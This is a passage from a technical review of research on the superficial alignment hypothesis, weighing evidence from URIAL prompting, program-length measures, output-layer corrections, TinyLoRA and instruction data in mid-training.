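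The share may not rise much even where ability matters most. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) ran a related comparison in the opposite direction, checking how often a base model's first choice was among a reference model's top three. Agreement fell from 99.17% to 97.78% as the problems became harder. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that as RLVR progressed on a Qwen2.5 maths model, the changes became increasingly concentrated in a small set of tokens, while most tokens stayed fairly stable. If training changes a few decisions and leaves the surrounding prose alone, the share should be low.

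A list of the shifted words also doesn't show what those words do. *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looked for tokens to which a model trained by reinforcement learning gave much more probability than its raw base model did. It found words such as "Therefore", "So" and "Adding", and interpreted them as pivots in reasoning. Lin and colleagues had found similar connecting words and interpreted them as style. Both could be right about their own texts, because "However" can introduce a disclaimer or change the direction of a derivation. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between base and chat-tuned models lies in stylistic tokens, but argues that reasoning abilities might be less superficial than the earlier findings implied.

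### URIAL

In a more demanding test, the base model writes the whole answer. Lin and colleagues built a prompt called URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment". It opens with instructions adapted from Llama-2-chat's system prompt, which describe a helpful, honest assistant that may decline some requests. Three questions with example answers follow. They ask how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where it fits and a closing summary. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every user.

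They tested it on just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 prompts they assembled from existing collections. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to the other 200, which were harmful requests, for safety. The table gives the average over the six aspects.

| Base model | Question in a plain template | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
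|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For Llama-2 7B, nearly all of the remaining gap comes from safety, on which the tuned version scored a perfect 5 and URIAL scored 4.29. Across the other five aspects, the tuned version averaged 4.36 and URIAL 4.34. The style of the examples mattered more than their relevance. When Lin and colleagues instead searched a collection of 800,000 instruction-response pairs for the examples closest to each question, the same model averaged 3.72.

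Human judges compared answers to 100 prompts from the base Mistral model with URIAL and from its tuned version, Mistral-Instruct. They rated the two answers equally good 71.1% of the time, preferred URIAL's 20.0% of the time, and preferred the tuned model's 8.9% of the time. Tuning may even have done some harm. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-Instruct answered no, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name and the date. This is a single example, but it fits the claim that the base model already contained the facts.

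The scores have the same weakness as LIMA's preference votes, since GPT-4 judged even factuality without an answer key. Lin and colleagues found that the open models, including those with URIAL, were weak at coding and maths, and they wrote that tuning may still be necessary for those tasks and for agents that interact with other software. URIAL is good evidence that a short prompt can elicit an assistant's manner and facts the model already had, but it adds little evidence for or against the claim about capabilities.

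### A harder benchmark

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench to test URIAL on more base models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* MT-Bench is a standard set of questions, each with a follow-up request, and GPT-4 scores the replies from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the paper's scores for the first and second turns.

| Base model | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
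|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5.75 / 3.91 | 7.14 / 5.91 |
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 5.86 | 7.31 / 6.39 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on the first turn only for Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Llama-2 7B with URIAL scored well below its tuned version here, though it had nearly matched it on just-eval-instruct. From Llama-2 70B to Llama-3 70B, the URIAL score barely changed, while the tuned version's score rose by more than 1.5 points. As with the rising GSM8K curves, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the newer post-training taught the model more or only drew out more of what it could already do.

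Part of the second-turn gap came from the format of the examples. URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, and when Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. LIMA's 30 added dialogues had a similar effect. Adding more high-quality examples also helped, but scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples and remained below those of the tuned models.

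Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and tuning on the same examples, from as few as 3 up to 4,000. With good examples, the two methods had almost identical scores on the first turn, but tuning was clearly better on the second. So a prompt can do much of what light tuning does with the same data. The official models were trained on far more than 4,000 examples and also had preference tuning, which may explain their lead.

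Much of the performance that seemed to come from URIAL's prompt can be had without it by not picking improbable tokens. Lin and colleagues had always taken the base model's most probable token, with a penalty for repetition, rather than sampling at random. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on the first turn, compared with 6.99 with URIAL and 8.06 for the tuned version.

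The examples seem to work mainly by showing what an answer looks like. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL and kept only the three answers, Mistral's score barely changed (6.94). Keeping only the questions lowered it to 5.90, below the score without examples. If the prompt includes both, the answers have to suit the questions. Pairing each question with the next one's answer lowered the score to 5.04, and using answers from a different category of task lowered it to 4.13.

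### Recovering what the tuned model would have written

A prompted base model can score highly without giving the same answers as the tuned model. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested more directly whether the answers match, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's test prompts.

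Lake and colleagues began with a known effect of tuning: a tuned model's answers to one question resemble each other more than a base model's do. They found that the tuned model tended to combine in one long answer what the base model spread over several, rather than lose that content. When asked what to take for a cold, the base model recommended a painkiller in one sample, recommended rest and fluids in another, and produced a fragment of data code in a third. The tuned model's single answer covered painkillers and rest but left out the code. Base model answers that contained something missing from the tuned model's answer were usually unhelpful.

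Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model reproduce the tuned model's answers. They measured the similarity of two answers by the word stems they share,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of stems in each. Two answers by Llama-2-chat to the same open-ended question had an average similarity of 0.34. The best prompt brought the Llama 2 base model to 0.33, almost as close to the tuned model as the tuned model is to itself. On the controversial questions the figures were 0.31 and 0.36. Lake and colleagues concluded that current alignment methods capture the useful, assistant-like part of a base model's behaviour without extending it.

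The best prompt, however, contained a summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to reproduce. GPT-4 wrote this summary from the tuned model's response. The base model then had to expand the summary in the right style, which took much less knowledge than answering unaided. The comparison is also uneven, because 0.33 is the closest of five attempts by the base model, while 0.34 is an average over pairs of the tuned model's answers. Lake and colleagues argue that a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently evoke it, but the closest of five attempts shows only that the prompt sometimes can.

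The principle also needs some limit on the prompt, because a long enough prompt could contain the whole answer, and the model would only have to copy it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set one by treating the prompt as a short program and counting its length. Lake and colleagues left out coding and other questions with narrow solutions because they were interested in variety of content, so their results concern facts, opinions and presentation rather than capabilities.

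### Following instructions without training on them

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt et al., 2024) reports a training counterpart to Zhao and colleagues' result with answers alone. Models tuned on responses, without the instructions those responses answered, went on to follow instructions in general. This training never paired a request with a reply, so it can't have taught the connection between them. The models must have had that connection before tuning.

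Training on a single narrow task had a similar effect. Hewitt and colleagues tuned models only to turn English requests into short Python programs, or only to write poems from their titles. The models did the trained task when an instruction resembled it, and answered other instructions normally. If they had learned how to respond to requests from the tuning data, they should have replied to everything in Python or verse. Hewitt and colleagues even got a model to follow instructions using an adapter made of simple rules, which change the model's token probabilities in ways not obviously related to instructions.

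This is stronger evidence than LIMA's for the hypothesis's claim about format. LIMA's thousand examples might have taught the model to answer requests, since each paired a request with an answer. In these experiments, the model could only have learned this in earlier training. But the results only concern whether a model responds to an instruction, and a response in the right form may still be incorrect.

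### When the base model has already seen chats

All of these experiments indicate that a model acquires the ability to act as an assistant before post-training, which for a raw base model means during pretraining. Lin and colleagues state, without giving a source, that their three base models had seen no instruction or preference tuning. If that is right, URIAL relied on what Llama-2 and Mistral had learned from forums, manuals, FAQs and similar text.

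The same prompt can work differently on a mid-trained base model. If the model was trained on a million requests followed by polite, structured replies near the end of its training, URIAL's three examples only need to signal that another such reply is due. A raw base model has to piece the behaviour together from the examples and from looser patterns in web text. The two models might write the same answer and get the same score, but in the mid-trained one the prompt has selected a format that developers trained on purpose, much as SFT would have. Its score would be evidence about mid-training and would not show that raw text was enough. Hewitt and colleagues' experiments have the same limit, because a mid-trained model could have learned to connect requests with replies directly from instruction data. The high MT-Bench score of an unprompted base model also has this limit, unless its developers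 disclose the training data.

The token test could be even more misleading. Instruction data in mid-training should move a base model's predictions closer to those of the finished assistant, so post-training would shift fewer tokens. Post-training would then look more superficial, even though developers had only moved some of the same teaching to an earlier stage.

Comparing a raw and a mid-trained checkpoint from the same training run would show how large these effects are, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison using either URIAL or the rank test. The nearest substitute is in *ReMiT*, where Huang and colleagues compared the token probabilities of a finished model, trained by reinforcement learning, with those of its base before and after mid-training. The finished model was much closer to the mid-trained checkpoint than to the raw one, as one would expect if mid-training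 makes some of the same changes as post-training. However, the choice of texts may have biased the result. Huang and colleagues describe the texts in one place as the finished model's own output and in another as samples from the mid-training data. If they came from the mid-training data, the raw checkpoint was the only one of the three that had not trained on that kind of text.

Huang and colleagues also gave raw and mid-trained checkpoints the same prompts, most of which included a few solved examples. They did the mid-training themselves, using 50 billion tokens from each developer's data mix.

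| Model | GSM8K, raw → mid-trained | Following checkable instructions, raw → mid-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 3.0% → 48.1% | 22.7% → 16.2% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 31.6% → 64.2% | 22.1% → 43.3% |
| Youtu-LLM 2B | 34.9% → 49.5% | 23.3% → 32.6% |

With eight worked solutions in the prompt, the raw OLMo model answered almost no maths problems correctly, while the mid-trained one answered nearly half correctly. An experimenter with only the mid-trained checkpoint might well have concluded that a prompt was enough to reveal what pretraining had taught. OLMo 2's mid-training mix includes GSM8K's training problems, so part of the improvement may come from practice on the type of question in the test. Instruction-following scores, based on requests that a program can check, such as a limit on length, roughly doubled for SmolLM3 after mid-training and fell for OLMo. Mid-training evidently doesn't make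 every base model easier to prompt into following instructions, and its effect probably depends on what each developer put into the mix.

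## Measuring adaptation by program length

A thousand tuning examples, a 1,011-token prompt and a few million extra weights are all small next to a language model, but their sizes are hard to compare with one another. Vergara-Browne and colleagues convert all three into bits. They ask how long the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task must be, and how much shorter it could be if it could use a pretrained model. If the model makes the program far shorter, most of the information the task requires was already in the model.

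### Task complexity

A task T has four parts in this framework: a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a function S that grades an output for a given input. For school maths, the inputs are word problems, the outputs are text, and S is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The score of a program P is its average grade,

score_T(P) = E_{x∼p}[S(x, P(x))],

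which for maths is simply its accuracy. The complexity of the task at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

The program must be self-contained. To solve 90% of word problems, it would have to include whatever it needed to know about English, shopping and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Now suppose the program can also read the weights θ of a language model, free of charge:

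C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

Such a program may run the model, train it further or ignore it, so access to θ never makes a task more complex. The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task at that score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that it could also help decide whether to publish a model's weights. If the difference is small for a dangerous task, publishing the weights doesn't make that task much easier.

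A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that some program of at most b bits gets the model to a score of δ. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks are complex on their own, but a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to them with a small b and a high δ. Since there is no principled way to choose b and δ, Vergara-Browne's team measured the whole trade-off between program length and score. The rising curves of Raghavendra and colleagues show part of this trade-off, so they do not contradict this version of the hypothesis.

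The definition replaces the vague words "knowledge" and "capabilities" with information, which isn't quite the same thing, because program length ignores computing time. A few kilobytes of code could hold the rules of chess and a procedure for training a player against itself, and after months of computing the player might be very good. Strong chess would then count as a task of low complexity, although most people would say that the program had learned a great deal. Reinforcement learning on a language model raises the same problem, since a short program could generate arithmetic problems, check the answers and train the model for weeks. So a low C(T_δ | θ) shows that a model needs little added information, but the model might still need a lot of learning. This matters less when the program is a short prompt, because the model reads it and answers straight away.

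### Examples, adapters and prompts as programs

In the experiments, a program is a Python script with a data file, and its length is their combined size. The three kinds of adaptation differ mainly in what the file contains.

For tuning on examples, the file holds the compressed examples. The script decompresses them, trains the model on them and runs it on the test questions. For an adapter, the file holds trained weights. The usual adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix and trains only the thin ones. Each trained weight takes 16 bits, except in Bayesian-LoRA, a variant that learns how much precision each matrix needs. For a prompt, the file holds compressed text, which the script puts before every test question.

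The language model itself is the compressor. Arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ q bits to encode a token to which the model gave probability q. A token with a probability of one in four takes 2 bits, and one with a probability near 1 takes almost none.

LIMA's tuning set has 750,000 tokens. Picking each one from a vocabulary of 128,000, the size of SmolLM3's, would take 17 bits per token, or almost 13 million bits in total. If the model predicted the text well enough to bring the average down to 2 bits per token, the whole set would take 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per weight takes about 110 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes, roughly 75,000 times as much.

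This way of counting favours models that have already seen similar text. If mid-training included thousands of worked solutions, the model may need fewer examples to reach a given score, and each example also takes fewer bits to encode because the model predicts it better.

Program length also excludes Python's libraries, including the code for running language models, and the search for a good program. If a program were built on LIMO's examples, for instance, only the problems that were finally chosen would count toward its length. This is reasonable for a measure of information, since a file of n bits can't convey more than n bits to the model, however much work went into choosing them.

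### Why the measurements are upper bounds

Task complexity is related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute either quantity in general. If a researcher finds a million-bit program that scores 70% on a task, the task's complexity at 70% is at most a million bits. A shorter program may exist even if no one has found it.

The bounds can be very loose. One earlier method compressed the difference between a base model and its tuned version to about one bit per weight, and its inventors took this as a sign of how little information tuning adds. For SmolLM3, that would still be 3 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the GSM8K tuning data at about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the tuning would be a hundred times shorter. (They write that results like the one-bit compression "understate"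 the information that tuning adds, but by their own numbers it is an overstatement.)

They also tried to shorten their programs by combining a few stored examples with a few trained weights. This didn't make them shorter, and they couldn't tell whether the programs were already close to the shortest possible length or the combination was a poor idea.

The bounds cover only half of the hypothesis, the complexity of a task given the pretrained model. Showing that the model makes the task much simpler also requires knowing how complex the task is without the model, and finding the shortest program for that seems hopeless. The researchers therefore chose tasks that are plausibly very complex without the model and measured only C(T_δ | θ).

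Program length also depends on the choice of machine. Switching from Python to another language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the task. That amount could be thousands of bits, which is small compared with the size of an adapter but could exceed the length of the shortest programs. For those, the difference in length between two programs on the same machine is more informative than the length of either.

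### What a few thousand bits can do

The main experiments used the raw base models SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Prompted with only a minimal template, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%.

Most of those bits were probably ordinary code. The script for running a model with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement required only about 1,400 more. If the program used a prompt, as most of the shortest ones did, its script took 3,704 bits and left 654 for the compressed text, enough for perhaps one or two worked solutions.

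This is better evidence for the claim about capabilities than LIMA or URIAL. The test has right and wrong answers, the model had not been through mid-training, and the added information is far too little to teach a model to solve word problems. Olmo 3 32B must have learned most of what it needed to score 72.2% in pretraining. Its pretraining data may well have included worked solutions from the web, but that is consistent with the hypothesis, which attributes capabilities to pretraining.

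More information helped only a little. The same model reached 78.4% with about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes, the size of one ImageNet picture), and the largest programs did not score much higher. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that the best possible score might take considerably more information, which would fit Raghavendra's finding that scores keep rising slowly with more tuning.

Translation followed a similar pattern. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's English-to-French score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. By the same arithmetic, a prompt of that length would contain only 288 bits (36 bytes) of compressed text. That seems too little to teach a model French, so the prompt presumably just made clear that a translation was wanted.

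The third task was IFEval, a set of requests with rules that software can check, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding commas. The models needed slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores. In a separate run, Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits for its best score on GSM8K, a maths test, and 25 million for its best score on IFEval. Because IFEval is almost entirely about format, this result counts against the expectation that format takes little information to learn. Following many exact rules reliably may take a lot of information, even when no single rule is hard.

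The best kind of program changed with the length allowed. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, prompts were best at the shortest lengths, tuning on stored examples at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. The three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis therefore cover different parts of the same curve of performance against program length.

### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then drew the curves for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B with random weights, after pretraining and after post-training. With random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6%, which took the 5 million bits mentioned above. After post-training, the model was already close to its best score at about 10,000 bits, and longer programs barely improved it. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible and that post-training "collapses"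 the complexity of reaching it.

Their definitions allow a rough limit on how much the later training added. Write θ₁ for the pretrained weights and θ₂ for the post-trained ones. The extra information that θ₂ contains about a task is

[C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ₂)] − [C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ₁)] = C(T_δ | θ₁) − C(T_δ | θ₂).

The unknown complexity without a model cancels out. Since no program has a negative length, the result can't exceed C(T_δ | θ₁). For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, that is at most 5 million bits when δ is 67.6%, so all the training between the two checkpoints added at most about 625 kilobytes of information towards that score. The training was superficial in that sense, although it used billions of tokens.

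This limit doesn't cover higher scores, and post-training did raise the best score. For SmolLM3, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program the team tried got the pretrained checkpoint to those higher scores. The later training may have supplied a lot of new information, or the team's tuning data may have been worse than Hugging Face's. For maths they used MetaMath, which expands the GSM8K training set to 395,000 examples, but they didn't try the long reasoning traces that Hugging Face used.

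The pretrained SmolLM3 also needed a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score. This seems to be the source of the abstract's statement that strong performance can require "programs of gigabytes". A program that long is as large as SmolLM3 itself, which has 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. It evidently contained a complete tuned copy of the model, which would work just as well without the original.

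A much shorter program may exist. The tuned weights came from training SmolLM3 on the maths data. If that data takes 30 million bits, a program that stored it and repeated the training could be less than a thousandth as long as one that stores the weights. The team tried programs that trained on the full dataset, but at learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, while the programs that stored full sets of weights used 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The shorter program may have performed worse only because nobody ran it at the right learning rate. If so, the gigabytes reflect which programs the team tried more than they reflect the pretrained model, and the collapse in program length after post-training is smaller than it looks.

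### Where mid-training went

The before-and-after comparison probably omits the mid-trained base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe the models compared only as the "final pre- and post-training checkpoints" and don't specify the first checkpoint further. They generally use "pre-trained" for a raw base model. In an appendix, they list mid-training separately from both pretraining and post-training, and they identify the post-trained Olmo 3 7B as the last checkpoint of the finished instruct version. If they use these terms consistently, the first checkpoint came before mid-training and the second came after both mid-training and post-training. They report no results for a mid-trained base model.

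The effect of mid-training would then count as an effect of post-training. For SmolLM3, this would credit post-training with the effect of a far larger, earlier stage. The summary for general readers on the Vergara-Browne paper's conference page describes training as having only two stages, so it does not distinguish mid-training from post-training.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the missing mid-training stage matters. With worked solutions in the prompt, their mid-trained SmolLM3 scored 64.2% on GSM8K, about twice the raw checkpoint's score. Vergara-Browne's team got at most 58.4% from the raw checkpoint with programs of any length. The six-point gap may mean little, because the teams tested the model differently. But a prompt with a few solutions is a program of several thousand bits, while the program that reached 58.4% was 50 billion bits long. Much of the collapse in program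 length therefore seems to have happened before post-training began.

A curve for the mid-trained checkpoint would show how much of the collapse came from mid-training. If the curve were nearly flat beyond 10,000 bits, like the finished model's, mid-training would account for the collapse, and post-training would have added little on these tasks. If it resembled the raw model's curve, the original interpretation would be right. The result could differ between GSM8K and IFEval, and between SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, whose developers gave them very different amounts of mid-training.

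Practice on similar tasks could also explain, more simply, why the finished models need so little help. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the post-training of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. SmolLM3's data, for instance, had synthetic questions based on the GSM8K training set and instructions built from IFEval's rules. A model that has practised a test's question type needs less information to do well on it, even if post-training hasn't made its older knowledge easier to reach in general.

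To separate the two effects, they repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, with written explanations. They plotted the curves in an appendix but gave no numbers for them in the text and drew no conclusion there. The numbers they do report for the collapse therefore all come from tasks the finished models had been trained on.

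None of this affects the 72.2% from Olmo 3 32B, which started from a raw checkpoint and involved no comparison with a later one.

### Changing only the output layer

A different way to define "superficial" is to restrict which part of the model may change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, allowed changes only to the output layer. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, and its output layer, a matrix W, turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Everything that relates one word of the text to another happens before the output layer. Chen's team kept all of that frozen and trained a correction ΔW, so that the base model's scores became

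(W + ΔW)h.

They trained the correction to imitate the token probabilities of the developer's tuned model on questions from four test collections. They left out reference answers so that the correction would copy only what tuning had already taught. They counted anything the corrected model could do as superficial and anything only the fully tuned model could do as deeper.

The table shows the base model, the base model with a corrected output layer, and the tuned model, in that order. An answer counts as harmful if a GPT model gave it the worst possible rating. TruthfulQA consists of questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods. Its column shows the share of answers that were both true and informative.

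| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful answers | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.7% → 14.0% → 23.0% | 66% → 0% → 0% | 34% → 66% → 68% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.6% → 22.6% → 32.4% | 80% → 0% → 0% | 23% → 55% → 71% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 22.4% → 27.7% → 44.0% | 92% → 12% → 6% | 33% → 64% → 75% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% → 67.0% → 72.3% | 29% → 0% → 0% | 40% → 65% → 74% |

The output layer was enough or nearly enough for safety, and enough to remove toxic language in all four models. On maths, it recovered a little over half of the gain for the two Llama models, but only a quarter for Mistral. Chen and colleagues conclude that a large part of alignment is superficial, especially for safety, but that reasoning and the use of context depend on something deeper.

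The positions of the changes fit Lin and colleagues' finding that tuned models differ most from their bases at the start of an answer. Correcting the output layer made the Llama-2 base model's predictions almost identical to the tuned model's over roughly the first ten tokens, but larger differences remained later in the answer. The first few words mostly determine whether an answer is a refusal, so a change that works well there should be good at producing refusals. The safety test used 100 openly harmful requests, which are the easiest to recognize and refuse immediately.

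In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry for $204, $160 and $330. The plain base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. The corrected model began with "To find the total cost" and worked out all three amounts correctly, but gave their sum as $894. The tuned model gave the correct total, $694. So a change in style had fixed the method, but the corrected model still got one digit of the sum wrong.

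Another test used a correction trained on Llama-2 7B and its chat version. The correction used only the base model's token scores, so it could also work on other models with the same vocabulary. It raised the 7B model's GSM8K score from 3.7% to 11.1% and, when applied to the 13B model, raised that model's score from 6.6% to 16.8%. The larger gain on the 13B model suggests that the correction was drawing on abilities the model already had.

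They also used this correction to repair a chat model after further tuning had raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%. With the correction attached, the rate fell to 8%, and the model's score on the MMLU exam dropped by only a point. URIAL's prompt barely helped, leaving the rate at 93%. At least in Llama-2-chat, tuning can remove the habit of refusing and a small correction can mostly restore it, without much effect on what the model knows.

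Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to call only this kind of change superficial. Researchers have had a similar argument about probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect information inside a network. Information that a linear probe misses may still be there in a form the probe can't detect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested the output-layer method on Olmo 3 7B, where it produced programs that were longer and less accurate than their best ones. An output layer has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so even this supposedly shallow change takes many bits.

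The objection seems right about failures. A prompt leaves every weight unchanged but affects the model's computation from the first layer on. If 1,400 extra bits can take Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, a base model may have a mathematical ability that a new output layer can't bring out. The gap on GSM8K therefore doesn't show that tuning taught the models new maths.

A success on Chen's test is more informative, because if the frozen part of a base model and a new output layer are enough to match the tuned model, the frozen part must already have been computing nearly everything the task required. The results on harmful requests are good evidence for the hypothesis in this sense. But the test covers Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen as their developers released them, so it can't distinguish between what they learned from raw text and what they learned in any later stage. The Qwen base model already solved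 63.8% of GSM8K and gave far fewer harmful answers than the others, as one might expect if its earlier training had included instructions and worked solutions.

### Thirteen trained numbers

The smallest changes so far come from reinforcement learning. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed an adapter called TinyLoRA that can have as few as one trained number. It changes a weight matrix W to

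W′ = W + U D (v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ,

where U, D and V come from the strongest components of W itself, and the P matrices are random and never change. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and many layers can share the same ones. In effect, the researchers fix a few random directions in advance, and training decides how far to move the model along each.

Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from a reported 76% to 91%. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. By Vergara-Browne's way of counting, the script would be much longer than the adapter.

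Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did far worse at this size, reaching 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A worked solution contains hundreds of words, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of them without indicating which matter for the answer. In reinforcement learning, each of the model's own attempts yields at most one bit, right or wrong. With four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and three passes through the set, the rewards contain no more than 90,000 bits. A tiny adapter can store a useful hint about how to answer, but not the phrasing of thousands of solutions.

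Since 208 bits are too few to teach a model arithmetic, the model must already have had nearly all of the ability or been close to having it. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already stored and only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. Their suggestion is close to the original wording of the hypothesis, and it is based on a test with right and wrong answers.

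But the model they started from was a finished assistant, so the result has the same limit as those of s1 and LIMO.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76% in the text, but a table in the same paper lists 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. A rise from 88.2% to about 91% would be much less remarkable. The table covers a second experiment on harder maths problems and gives the following averages over six tests.

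| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

On these figures, training 196 numbers gave the Instruct model 87% of the improvement from full training. However, the top and bottom rows come from an earlier study, SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained open *base* models, according to its title. If its figures are for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first column compares two different models, and some of the ten-point gain attributed to 13 numbers would come from Alibaba's post-training.

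The second column doesn't have this problem, assuming that Qwen2.5-7B-Math is a base model, as its name suggests. Here 196 numbers gave only 29% of the full improvement, and 392 numbers, still under a kilobyte, gave 70%. This is the closest the paper comes to testing the hypothesis on a model without post-training, although the developer had specialised this model in mathematics.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention differences in architecture or pretraining as possible reasons, and add that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. If it had, the adapter could be small because of what Alibaba put into the earlier training data, and a raw base model trained on less mathematics would need a longer program.

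*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, 2026) tested a series of surprising claims about reinforcement learning on different models and tasks, and found that many of the effects appeared only where the model was already well suited to the task. In harder settings, the unusual techniques taught the models little, while standard reinforcement learning still worked. TinyLoRA's results may have the same limitation. Its best results are for Qwen models on school and competition maths, which those models were already good at, and Morris and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

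## What instruction data in mid-training does to a base model

Mid-training adds instruction data, but it also changes the learning rate and the quality of the text, so gains like those Huang and colleagues found on school maths could come from any of these changes. To find out what the instruction data contributes, a developer has to train two models that differ only in whether their mid-training includes it.

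### Bilibili's two runs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a pair in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They work at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, and trained a 1.9-billion-parameter model on 2.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. For this experiment, they took one checkpoint from before the learning rate began to fall and continued training it in two runs of 50,000 steps, lowering the rate in both. Both runs used natural text with an increased share of books, papers and encyclopedias, and one also included 7% instruction data.

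| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in English) | 43.75 | 51.21 | +7.46 |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 42.35 | 49.79 | +7.44 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 43.61 | 52.41 | +8.80 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 42.75 | 59.57 | +16.82 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 61.61 | 78.86 | +17.25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.41 |
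| GSM8K (school maths) | 12.81 | 28.89 | +16.08 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.20 | 18.29 | +6.09 |

Li and colleagues interpret this as inflated benchmark scores, with an effect large enough to reorder public leaderboards. They describe the other gains as comparable to the seven points on MMLU, but the gains on GSM8K and the two ARC tests were more than twice as large. They don't discuss the drop on HellaSwag. Scores also rose sharply in both runs once the learning rate began to fall, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of the instruction data.

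If the batches were the same size as in the main training run, each run covered about 200 billion tokens, and 7 per cent of them, about 14 billion, were instruction data. That much text could easily have taught the model facts and skills as well as a way of answering.

### Knowledge, test format or test questions

The higher scores have at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned things from the instruction data that it didn't learn from the natural text. The instruction data may have made it familiar with the format of test questions. Or the data may have contained some of the test questions, or close copies of them.

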